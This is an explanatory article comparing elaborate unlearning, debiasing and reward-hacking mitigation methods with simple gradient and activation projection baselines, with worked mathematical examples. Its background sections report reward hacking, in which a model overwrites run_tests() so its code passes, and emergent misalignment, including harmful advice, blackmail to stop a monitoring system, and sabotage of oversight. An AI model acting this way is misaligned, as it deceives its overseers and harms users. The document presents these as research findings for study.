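# When elaborate safety training methods fail to beat simple projection baselines

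## Unlearning, debiasing and reward hacking: the background

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece (a token) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to remove something from a trained model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, or a habit of cheating when a computer grades its work. Researchers have proposed many training methods for this, some of them elaborate, with several competing objectives or a second network to train alongside the first. Projection is a far simpler method that subtracts whatever lies along one chosen direction in the model's numbers. Comparisons between elaborate training methods and projection mostly concern unlearning, debiasing and reward hacking.

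### Three things to take out of a model

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of part of a trained model's training data. That part is called the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets the strict goal that the model should behave as if it had trained only on the retain set. Developers could achieve this exactly by retraining from scratch without the forget set, but that usually takes too much compute for a large language model, so they look for methods that need less.

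Privacy law is one motive for unlearning. European and Californian rules give people a right to have their data deleted, and a model may have memorised a private person's details from a single web page. To study this case, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with 20 questions and answers about things like birthplace, parents and books. They fine-tuned a model on all 200 (fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a small dataset) and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because no real text mentions these people, the researchers know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from. They can also train a second model that never saw the forgotten authors and compare the model that underwent unlearning with it.

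Hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from the knowledge a model should keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the aim is to lower a model's accuracy on them without reducing its general ability. The questions cover a "yellow" band of knowledge, such as expert virology, that borders on the most dangerous material but does not include it. The model should retain a "green" band of ordinary biology. The 2024 paper counts 4,157 questions, but the version used in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668, so scores from different papers may come from slightly different tests. Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25%. Because this knowledge is scattered through pretraining data, researchers usually have no model trained without it to compare against. A low WMDP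 score is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than a match with a retrained model on TOFU.

Debiasing means stopping a system from relying on an attribute, such as gender, that should not affect its output. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the sentence stating each person's occupation and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest. In one invented example, Nancy Lee is a graduate of Lehigh University with years of experience in weight-loss surgery and patient support, and the correct label is nurse. The researchers measured bias by comparing the shares of women and men in each occupation whom the classifier labelled correctly. For surgeons, a simple classifier based only on which words occur was correct for 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women. Women made up 14.6% of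 the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those labelled correctly, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would see the profession as even more male than it is.

Deleting first names and words like "she" and "his" narrows the gaps but doesn't close them. Classifiers trained to guess gender from the remaining text were still right about 66 to 68% of the time on a balanced sample, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, because words such as "husband" and "women" still indicate gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this with blind orchestra auditions, where a curtain hides the musician but the sound of her shoes can still be heard.

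A bias can run in either direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed language models pairs of job candidates with matching qualifications and names that signalled different genders, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. The target for debiasing is therefore a gap near zero, and a method that always pushes in the same direction could make a current model worse. Bias in hiring software is also a legal issue. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

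Reward hacking arises when a model is trained on a score, called the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers wanted, which nobody can write down in full. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking as what happens when training shifts a model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward while the true reward falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

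The coding example comes from Aria Wong's *Steering RL Training* (2025). Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gets LeetCode programming problems and earns reward when its code passes the tests. The prompt names the function that runs the tests, run_tests(). A loophole lets the model define its own function with that name and replace the real tests with, for instance, a function that checks nothing. Wong counts an answer as a hack when the code passes only the model's own tests and fails the real ones. The loophole is close to a mistake a researcher could make by accident. Before this training, the model almost never exploits it, so any hacking that appears later comes from the training. A companion paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, adds a second environment of medical conversations, where flattering the user earns part of the reward.

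### Gradients, adapters and rewards

All of these methods adjust weights, and they share a small vocabulary. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output was on some example. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves the weights the other way. One such move is an update step, and in its plainest form it is

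$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient averaged over a batch of examples, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. With too low a rate the model barely changes; with too high a rate it can fall apart. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into moves. Adam, a very common one, keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the move for each weight separately, so the weights need not travel exactly along the current gradient. Flipping the minus sign to a plus gives gradient ascent, which raises the loss. Applied to the forget set, it is the crudest form of unlearning, an attempt to run the original training backwards.

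Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A cheaper option is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, from the paper *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices beside them. Where a layer had a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it now uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries; an adapter of rank 32 for it has 262,144, a sixty-fourth as many. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, LoRA can cut the number of trainable ones 10,000-fold.

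LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures, according to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025). They also need different settings. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher, and people who switch to it often forget to change the old one. That mistake can make a good method perform badly in a comparison.

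Reinforcement learning replaces the correct answer with a score. The model (in this role researchers call it the policy) writes an answer, a grader returns a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives an advantage:

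$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule limits how much each update can gain from changing a probability by a large amount. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that this network is typically as large as the model, and that GRPO drops it and uses the group's average reward instead.

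Under this formula, a hack can spread fast. Suppose the model writes sixteen answers to a problem that is too hard for it. Fifteen fail and score 0, and one overwrites the tests and scores 1. The mean is 1/16, so the cheating answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each failed answer gets roughly −0.26. If all sixteen had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Every token of the cheating answer shares the same advantage, so training reinforces its useful lines of code as much as the line that overwrites the tests.

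One common restraint is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when they agree. Developers keep a frozen reference copy of the model, usually from before the reinforcement learning, and train for

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ holds back hacks, but it holds back honest learning as well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the term as a standard part of GRPO, yet *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, so the name of the algorithm does not settle whether a given experiment had one. Some unlearning methods borrow the idea and penalise divergence from the original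 model on the retain set.

Wong's recipe runs GRPO for 200 update steps with sixteen answers per problem, LoRA adapters of rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.00007.

A baseline is the model or method that a new method has to beat. It can be the untouched model, a simpler method, or, in Wong's case, the same model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed. (Reinforcement learning papers also use the word for the expected reward that they subtract from the actual reward.) In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method and run it again to see whether the result changes. If the method works equally well without that part, the part contributed little.

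### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

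Emergent misalignment can arise without training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Bad health or legal advice had similar effects, and so did reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. The reinforcement learning result is more telling because a reward is only a number and gives the model no malicious text to copy. The researchers suggest that training activates a representation the model already had.

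Reward hacking may also lead to broader misalignment, though the evidence is mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger open model than Wong's, on 103 coding problems with hints about how to cheat and deliberately wrong tests. Runs that learned to hack became more misaligned in scenarios far from coding, including one where the model could blackmail someone to stop the launch of a monitoring system, while runs that never learned to hack did not. After reward hacking on real coding tasks, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

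Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes, that appears outside the training domain in both the prompt and the content of the reply, and that does not come from a loss of capability. They include the last condition because a model that training has damaged also gives bad answers. Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a latent "misaligned persona" encoded in a few directions inside the model, while others point to the intent that the training data implies, or to the training process itself. If the persona account is right, a projection has specific directions to remove. It is much less clear what a projection should remove if one of the other accounts is right.

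### Remove one thing, keep the rest

In every one of these cases the developer wants to remove one thing and leave everything else alone, so a method needs two scores.

| Problem | What should go | What should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Private text (TOFU) | Knowledge of the forgotten authors | Answers about other invented authors, real authors and the world |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Accuracy above the 25% that guessing gives | Accuracy on MMLU, a general test across 57 subjects |
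| Gender in a classifier | The gap between women and men in correct labels | Overall accuracy in naming occupations |
| Overwriting tests | Hacks on problems with the loophole open | Correct solutions on problems with it closed |
| Emergent misalignment | Malicious answers to unrelated prompts | Coherence and capability |

A method can easily score well on either removing unwanted behavior or preserving ability if the other is ignored. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything has, in a sense, forgotten what it was supposed to forget. Similarly, a classifier that labels every person a professor treats men and women identically, and a coding model that submits no code never tampers with a test. Leaving a model unchanged preserves its ability perfectly.

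Most methods fall between these extremes and have a setting, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or the number of steps, that can be raised to remove more but then also does more damage. Running a method at many settings traces a trade-off curve. If one method removes more than another but also does more damage, a single point from each curve cannot show which is better, because the method that removed less may only have been run at a weaker setting.

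Projection removes the part of a gradient, or of the model's internal representation of a text, that lies along a chosen direction. It takes about one line of code and doesn't require a second network or balancing objectives. Researchers who report a gain from a more complicated method should therefore compare it with projection to see whether projection would have done as well.

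## Gradient projection and concept erasure: what the baselines compute

### Removing one direction from a gradient

Gradient projection uses two gradients. The task gradient $g$ is the gradient of the loss the developer wants to lower. The protected gradient $r$ is the gradient of the loss on the protected data, the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. In unlearning, the protected data is the retain set, and $g$ is the gradient of the forget-set loss with its sign flipped, because the developer wants that loss to rise.

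The dot product $g \cdot r$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way, negative when they point apart and zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles). Projection subtracts from $g$ whatever part of it lies along $r$:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot r}{|r|^2}\, r,$$

where $|r|^2 = r \cdot r$. The result always satisfies $g' \cdot r = 0$. That matters because a small step $u$ changes the protected loss by about $r \cdot u$. With the plain update rule $u = -\eta g'$, this change is zero.

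Suppose a model has two weights, the task loss has gradient $g = (3, 4)$, and the protected loss has gradient $r = (1, -2)$. Then $g \cdot r = 3 - 8 = -5$ and $|r|^2 = 5$, so $g' = (3,4) + (1,-2) = (4, 2)$, which is orthogonal to $r$ because $4 - 4 = 0$. A step along the original gradient would raise the protected loss by $5\eta$. The projected step leaves the protected loss unchanged and still lowers the task loss, by $20\eta$ instead of $25\eta$.

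*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that among all steps of a given length that leave the retain loss unchanged to first order, a step in the projected direction raises the forget loss fastest. To first order, the increase is $\sin\theta$ times that of an unprojected step of the same length, where $\theta$ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. In the example, $\sin\theta$ is about 0.89, so projection makes the increase about 11% smaller. If the gradients are parallel, $\sin\theta$ and the projected gradient are both zero, so training stops.

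Reversing the protected gradient to $r = (-1, 2)$ changes the dot product to $+5$, but the formula still gives $(3,4) - (-1,2) = (4,2)$. This time the original step would have lowered the protected loss by $5\eta$, and the projection removes that improvement.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) avoid this by applying the formula only when the gradients conflict, meaning $g \cdot r$ is negative. Their method, PCGrad, trains one network on several tasks. With $r = (-1, 2)$, it would leave $(3, 4)$ unchanged. It also treats the tasks as equals and projects each task's gradient against the others in random order, whereas unlearning methods usually protect only one side. Always projecting keeps the protected loss constant, while projecting only on conflict allows it to fall. Papers call both rules "gradient projection", so researchers comparing methods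 should state which one they used.

### Several directions, and keeping instead of removing

A single $r$ is usually an average over a batch of protected examples, so a step orthogonal to $r$ can still raise the loss on some of them. Suppose two of the examples have gradients $(1, -2)$ and $(1, 2)$. Their mean is $(1, 0)$, and a step along $(0, -1)$ is orthogonal to it. That step raises the loss on the first example by 2 per unit of length and lowers it on the second by the same amount.

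OrthoGrad, the method of Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, protects each example in the retain batch separately. It computes one gradient per example and turns them into an orthonormal basis $q_1, \dots, q_k$, a set of directions of length one at right angles to each other that span the same subspace. Then it removes them all:

$$g' = g - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g \cdot q_i)\, q_i.$$

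The conversion to a basis is necessary because the raw gradients are not orthogonal, so subtracting the component along one can bring back a component along another.

Shamsian and colleagues justify the rule geometrically. With $d$ weights and $N$ retain examples, the weight settings that keep every retain loss at its original value form a smooth surface of dimension $d - N$, provided the losses are smooth and the $N$ gradients are independent. The directions along this surface are those orthogonal to all $N$ gradients. Staying on the surface exactly would require computing every retain example's gradient at every step and returning to the surface after each move, so OrthoGrad uses only one batch. Its final update also mixes in the average retain gradient, which trains the model on the retain set, so a good score for OrthoGrad is not evidence for projection alone.

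A method can also use the same basis to keep only the part of the update inside the subspace, $\sum_i (g \cdot q_i)\, q_i$. In the two-weight example, keeping only the direction of $r = (1,-2)$ gives $(-1, 2)$, which is the part that projection removed. With ten million trainable weights, keeping only sixteen directions discards nearly all of the gradient, while projecting out the same sixteen leaves it almost intact. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places SEMU among the methods that keep only a subspace, since SEMU confines updates to a small one built mainly from the forget set. Restricting the update this way limits the damage, but it guarantees nothing for the retain set unless the subspace happens to be orthogonal to the retain gradients.

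### Adam can undo the projection

Everything so far assumed that the weights move exactly along $-g'$. Most language models train with Adam, whose step for each weight is

$$u = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of that weight's gradients, $\hat v$ a running average of their squares, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step the averages contain one gradient only, so each entry is divided by its own size and just the sign survives. Adam turns the projected gradient $(4, 2)$ into a step of $-\eta(1, 1)$. The dot product with $r = (1,-2)$ is $+\eta$, so the protected loss rises.

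The original gradient $(3, 4)$ has the same signs, so Adam would have taken the same step without the projection.

On later steps the distortion is usually milder. Adam's scaling can be written as a diagonal matrix $D$, with one factor per weight, so that the step is roughly $-\eta D g'$. If every factor were equal, $D$ would change only the step's length, and the step would stay orthogonal. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) bounds the leak by a quantity proportional to how uneven the factors are. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring the leak directly, with and without projection, as the share of the rescaled gradient's length that lies in the protected subspace. In the first Adam step above, that share is 32% with or without projection. Momentum adds a further problem because $\hat m$ contains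 old gradients that were orthogonal to old values of $r$. Weight decay adds another because it shrinks the weights whatever the gradient is.

Yu and colleagues simply pass the projected gradient to the optimizer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *UP-MOPD*, prove that this is equivalent to projecting the step itself under the plain update rule, and they construct a case in which uneven scaling breaks the constraint. Their remedy is to let Adam propose a step $u_0$ from the unmodified gradient and correct it afterwards. For a single protected loss, the correction is

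$$u = u_0 - \frac{\max(r \cdot u_0,\, 0)}{|r|^2}\, r.$$

In the example it replaces $-\eta(1, 1)$ with $-\eta(1.2, 0.6)$, which is orthogonal to $r$.

Zhou and colleagues instead change the meaning of "orthogonal". Their central result is that an update leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order if and only if it is orthogonal to the retain gradients in the optimizer's own geometry, where the dot product weights each entry by a factor taken from the optimizer. For a fixed scaling $D$, the requirement on the gradient handed to Adam is $r^\top D g' = 0$, and one projection that meets it is

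$$g' = g - \frac{r^\top D g}{r^\top D r}\, r.$$

Suppose $D$ halves the second entry and leaves the first unchanged. Then $r^\top D g = 3 - 4 = -1$ and $r^\top D r = 3$, so $g' = (3\tfrac13, 3\tfrac13)$. This gradient is not orthogonal to $r$ in the ordinary sense, but Adam rescales it to $(3\tfrac13, 1\tfrac23)$, which is orthogonal to $r$.

The weighting must make the ordinary dot product of the raw protected gradient and the optimizer's actual step zero. Zhou and colleagues weight the entries by the *square* of Adam's scaling in an appendix but list the scaling itself in their ablation, and only the latter satisfies this condition. In the example just given, the squared version raises the protected loss by $2.5\eta$, more than the increase of $\eta$ without projection. The printed algorithm also keeps some components of the forget gradient that oppose the retain gradient. Under the paper's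 own update rule, these components raise the retain loss rather than lower it as the paper claims, and PCGrad removes them.

In an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the benefit of projection came from the simple version, which uses the ordinary dot product. A score for how much of the text the model was meant to forget could still be extracted fell from 0.39 without projection to 0.21 with the ordinary dot product and 0.17 with Adam's geometry.

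Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to project before or after Adam. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight student model to combine the skills of a medical teacher and a general one. The average over eight scores was 60.03 when they projected the step after Adam, 59.00 when they projected the gradient before Adam, and 59.13 when they projected neither. These scores are averaged over the last three training checkpoints (saved copies of the model), so they are little guide to how much another run would differ.

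Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, found a much larger effect in the other direction. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to label sentiment with codes and checked whether it still gave answers it had given correctly before. Across eight seeds, the model kept 5.43% of those answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.07% when they projected Adam's step, and 97.83% when they projected the gradient before applying Adam. On a separate set of answers the gap was smaller, 3.65% against 54.58%.

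The placement with the cleaner guarantee did far worse. One difference is that projecting the gradient keeps the conflicting part out of Adam's running averages, while projecting the step leaves it in. Ma and colleagues did not isolate this as the cause, and the two papers differ in task, model and training method. A projection baseline that fails in one position may need to be tried in the other.

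### What "unchanged to first order" leaves out

Projecting the actual step correctly doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old behaviour. Earlier in their study, Ma and colleagues checked 8,192 projected updates across two models, and every update satisfied the constraint. Yet one of the models, Mistral, kept only about 4% of the answers it had got right before training.

They account for the change in the protected loss $L$ term by term. Let $h_t$ be the stored gradient used for the projection at step $t$, $p_t$ the up-to-date gradient on the same small sample of protected examples, $r_t$ the true gradient of $L$, and $u_t$ the step. Then

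$$L_{\text{end}} - L_{\text{start}} = \sum_t \Big[\, h_t \cdot u_t + (p_t - h_t)\cdot u_t + (r_t - p_t)\cdot u_t + c_t \Big].$$

Projection controls only $h_t \cdot u_t$. The difference $p_t - h_t$ grows as the stored gradient goes out of date. The difference $r_t - p_t$ arises because a few examples stand in for all the behaviour worth protecting. The last term, $c_t$, comes from curvature, because a step in a direction that is flat at the start can still increase the loss.

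A stale gradient can do a lot of harm even in a simple case. Suppose the protected loss is $\tfrac12|\theta|^2$, half the squared distance from the origin, and the model starts at $(1, 0)$, where the gradient is also $(1, 0)$. If that gradient is stored and the model takes ten steps of 0.1 along $(0, 1)$, each step is exactly orthogonal to the stored gradient, but the model ends at $(1, 1)$ and the loss doubles from 0.5 to 1. If the gradient is refreshed before every step and the steps turn to stay orthogonal to it, the loss rises only to about 0.55, and this remaining increase is due to curvature.

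Cai and colleagues bound the curvature term for one step of length $\rho$ by $\tfrac12 M \rho^2$, where $M$ is the largest curvature along the step. Halving the step length cuts this bound to a quarter, but covering the same distance then takes twice as many steps, so the total bound falls by half. A projection that fails at one learning rate may therefore work at a lower one.

If sampling error puts the estimated protected gradient off by an angle $\alpha$, a step orthogonal to the estimate can still have a dot product of up to $|r||u|\sin\alpha$ with the true gradient. At 30 degrees, that is half of the worst possible damage. Individual answers can change even if the average loss does not, because a model that always picks the most likely token can give a different answer when two close probabilities shift slightly.

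With low-rank adapters, projection acts on the entries of the small matrices $A$ and $B$. The full weights depend on the product $BA$, so two changes that are orthogonal in these entries may not be orthogonal in the weights of the adapted model.

### Erasing a concept from representations

Concept erasure works on representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for a text at some layer. The attribute to remove might be gender, and the aim is that a linear classifier can no longer read it. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Activation projection is the basic tool:

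$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\, w,$$

where $x$ is the representation and $w$ a direction of length one. The methods differ mainly in how they choose $w$.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, $(s + n,\; n)$, where $s$ is $+1$ for biographies of women and $-1$ for biographies of men, with equally many of each. The variable $n$ is unrelated information worth keeping, with mean 0 and variance 1.

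Difference-of-means projection takes $w$ along the line between the average representations of the two classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) calls it Mean Projection. The two averages in the example are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so $w = (1, 0)$ and every representation becomes $(0, n)$. This removes the gender signal and keeps one copy of $n$. For an attribute with $k$ classes, the method needs $k - 1$ projections. Its theoretical weakness is that a few outliers can pull a class's average away from most of its members.

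Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and removes the direction the classifier used. Then it trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, describe each round as one more factor in a growing product:

$$P_{i+1} = P_i\,(I - w_i w_i^\top).$$

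Here $w_i$ is the unit-length coefficient vector of round $i$'s classifier, $P_i$ is the projection so far, and $I$ is the identity matrix. One round is rarely enough because several directions can each carry part of the signal.

In the example, the best linear classifier subtracts the second number from the first, since $(s+n) - n = s$. INLP removes that direction, $(1, -1)$. The sum of the two numbers, $s + 2n$, remains and still depends on gender. A second round removes that too, which leaves nothing of the representation, not even $n$, so the classifier's best direction was the wrong one to delete. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, INLP can remove more directions than necessary, even though removing a single one, the covariance between representation and attribute, would be enough. For gender in word vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues say INLP usually takes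 10 to 15 rounds.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose a more elaborate alternative, R-LACE, which trains a classifier to predict the attribute and a projection to maximize the classifier's loss.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, establishes exactly what a linear method has to achieve. Its main theorem says that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can reach a lower loss than one that ignores the representation and always gives the same prediction, for any loss that is convex in the prediction.
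- Every class has the same average representation.
- Every number in the representation has zero covariance with the attribute.

If all classes have the same average representation, no linear classifier can do better than a constant under a convex loss, which curves upward everywhere. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output on the class's average representation, so its average output is the same for every class. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss is never below the loss of a constant predictor that always gives that output. The converse holds for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. If a constant is the best linear predictor, the gradient of the loss must be zero there, which requires the class averages to be equal.

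Mean Projection therefore already prevents linear classifiers from predicting the attribute, and neither more rounds nor a more powerful adversary can improve on that. Any advantage over Mean Projection must come from preserving more of the remaining information or from an effect on nonlinear classifiers.

Preserving more is where LEACE improves on Mean Projection. Among all maps that multiply the representation by a fixed matrix, add a constant and achieve equal averages, LEACE changes the representations least in mean squared distance. It does so for every way of measuring distance that comes from an inner product, all at once. Its formula is

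$$x' = x - S^{+} Q Q^\top S\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The matrix $S$ "whitens" the data, meaning that it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, and $S^{+}$ reverses this. The columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the whitened directions that covary with the attribute. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

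$$x' = x - \frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c^\top \Sigma^{-1} c}\; c,$$

where $c$ is the covariance between representation and attribute and points along the difference of the class averages. LEACE subtracts along the same direction as Mean Projection but decides differently how much to subtract. In the example it reads off the difference of the two numbers, which is $s$, and subtracts exactly that from the first. The result is $(n, n)$, with both copies of $n$ intact. The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE, 2 for Mean Projection and 3 for two rounds of INLP.

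This kind of projection is oblique, because the direction it subtracts differs from the one it measures along. An orthogonal projection doesn't necessarily do the least damage, although earlier work assumed it must because it moves each point to the nearest place in a given subspace. The averages can be equal without the points landing in that subspace.

### What a nonlinear classifier can still find

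Classes with equal averages can differ in every other respect. Suppose one class has the values $-1$, $-1$ and $2$, and the other always has the value $0$. Both average zero, so the theorem applies, but a nonlinear rule that checks whether a value is far from zero separates them perfectly. Even a linear cutoff at $-0.5$ classifies five cases in six correctly when the classes are equally common. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and classification error isn't convex.

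Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict the gender association of word vectors with 81.6% accuracy after Mean Projection and 85.0% after INLP. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may keep using an attribute that no linear classifier detects. To limit this, *LEACE* adds concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a nonlinear classifier and moves each representation along the classifier's gradient at that point. The direction varies from text to text, so no fixed projection can reproduce the result.

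The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages. The class averages of new texts will differ slightly from these estimates, and may differ a lot if the texts are of a different kind.

### Three places to project

In the forward pass, a layer with weights $W$ turns its input $x$ into an activation $y = Wx$. In the backward pass, the layer receives $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. It uses $\delta$ to compute its own weight gradient, $G = \delta x^\top$, and sends $W^\top \delta$ to earlier layers. A developer can remove a direction from $y$, $\delta$ or $G$ using similar formulas, but the effects are quite different.

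Removing a direction $v$ from the activation $y$ changes the model's output immediately, without any training. The change lasts only as long as the projection is applied, but a developer can make it permanent by building the projection into $W$.

Removing $v$ from the backward signal $\delta$ does not change the current output. This layer and the earlier ones no longer receive a gradient to move $y$ along $v$. Later layers still train normally, so they can learn to make more use of what the activation already contains along $v$.

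Projecting the weight gradient $G$ is the operation from the start of this section. Its directions live among the weights, so for a single layer the protected gradient is a whole matrix $R$. Take $x = (1, 2)$, $\delta = (3, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$. The weight gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Projecting the backward signal turns $\delta$ into $(0, 1)$ and sets the top row of $G$ to zero. If the protected gradient $R$ comes from an example with backward signal $v$ and input $(2, -1)$, it has top row $(2, -1)$ and zeros below. Its dot product with the original $G$ is $6 - 6 = 0$, so projecting the weight gradient changes nothing. If the protected input were $(1, 2)$, the same as the current one, the two operations would give the same result. Projecting the backward signal blocks a kind of change for every input, while projecting the weight gradient blocks only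 changes that affect the protected examples.

Some methods combine these operations, such as Zhou and colleagues' FG-OrIU, which projects both the forward features and the backward gradients. A developer can also combine them without noticing, because when a model is trained with an activation projection in place, the chain rule applies the transpose of that projection to the backward signal. The transpose of an orthogonal projection removes the same direction from $\delta$, but the transpose of LEACE removes a different one because the subtracting and measuring directions swap roles. Projecting activations during training therefore changes both what the model computes and what it learns, and a developer can't tell which change produced a good result without a control run that projects only the backward signal.

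## What a tie with a simple baseline shows

Suppose a researcher runs a projection alongside an elaborate method and the two get about the same score. It is tempting to conclude that nobody needed the elaborate method. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The simple method scores as well as the elaborate one.
2. Both had equal tuning, data and compute.
3. The score measures what the developer wants.

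If all three hold, the elaborate method's added complexity is unnecessary for that goal in that setting. The method may still work very well, but a developer could have got the same result with the simple baseline.

### Gradient surgery as the elaborate method

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have already debated whether elaborate methods beat simple baselines, but in their case gradient projection was the elaborate method. Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad in 2020 and reported that it beat training on the sum of the tasks' losses. Two groups ran similar comparisons in 2022.

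*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested a baseline that minimised the sum of the task losses, counting every task equally. The baseline included ordinary protections against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights and early stopping. Neither PCGrad nor any of four rival methods consistently beat it on image tasks or simulated robot-arm tasks. Earlier papers had put PCGrad ahead on the robot tasks, and Kurin and colleagues attribute part of that lead to a baseline that didn't put the tasks' rewards on a common scale.

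In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) kept the task weights fixed during each training run but tuned them across runs. They trained 54 small networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, using nine mixes of the two languages and six learning rates. The best of these models formed a trade-off curve between French and Chinese performance. PCGrad and the other specialised optimizers produced results on that curve but never beyond it.

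Algebra explains part of this. Take again the two-weight model with gradients $g = (3,4)$ and $r = (1,-2)$, and treat them as two tasks. PCGrad projects each against the other and adds the results:

$$(4,\,2) + (1.6,\,-1.2) = (5.6,\,0.8) = 1.2\,g + 2\,r.$$

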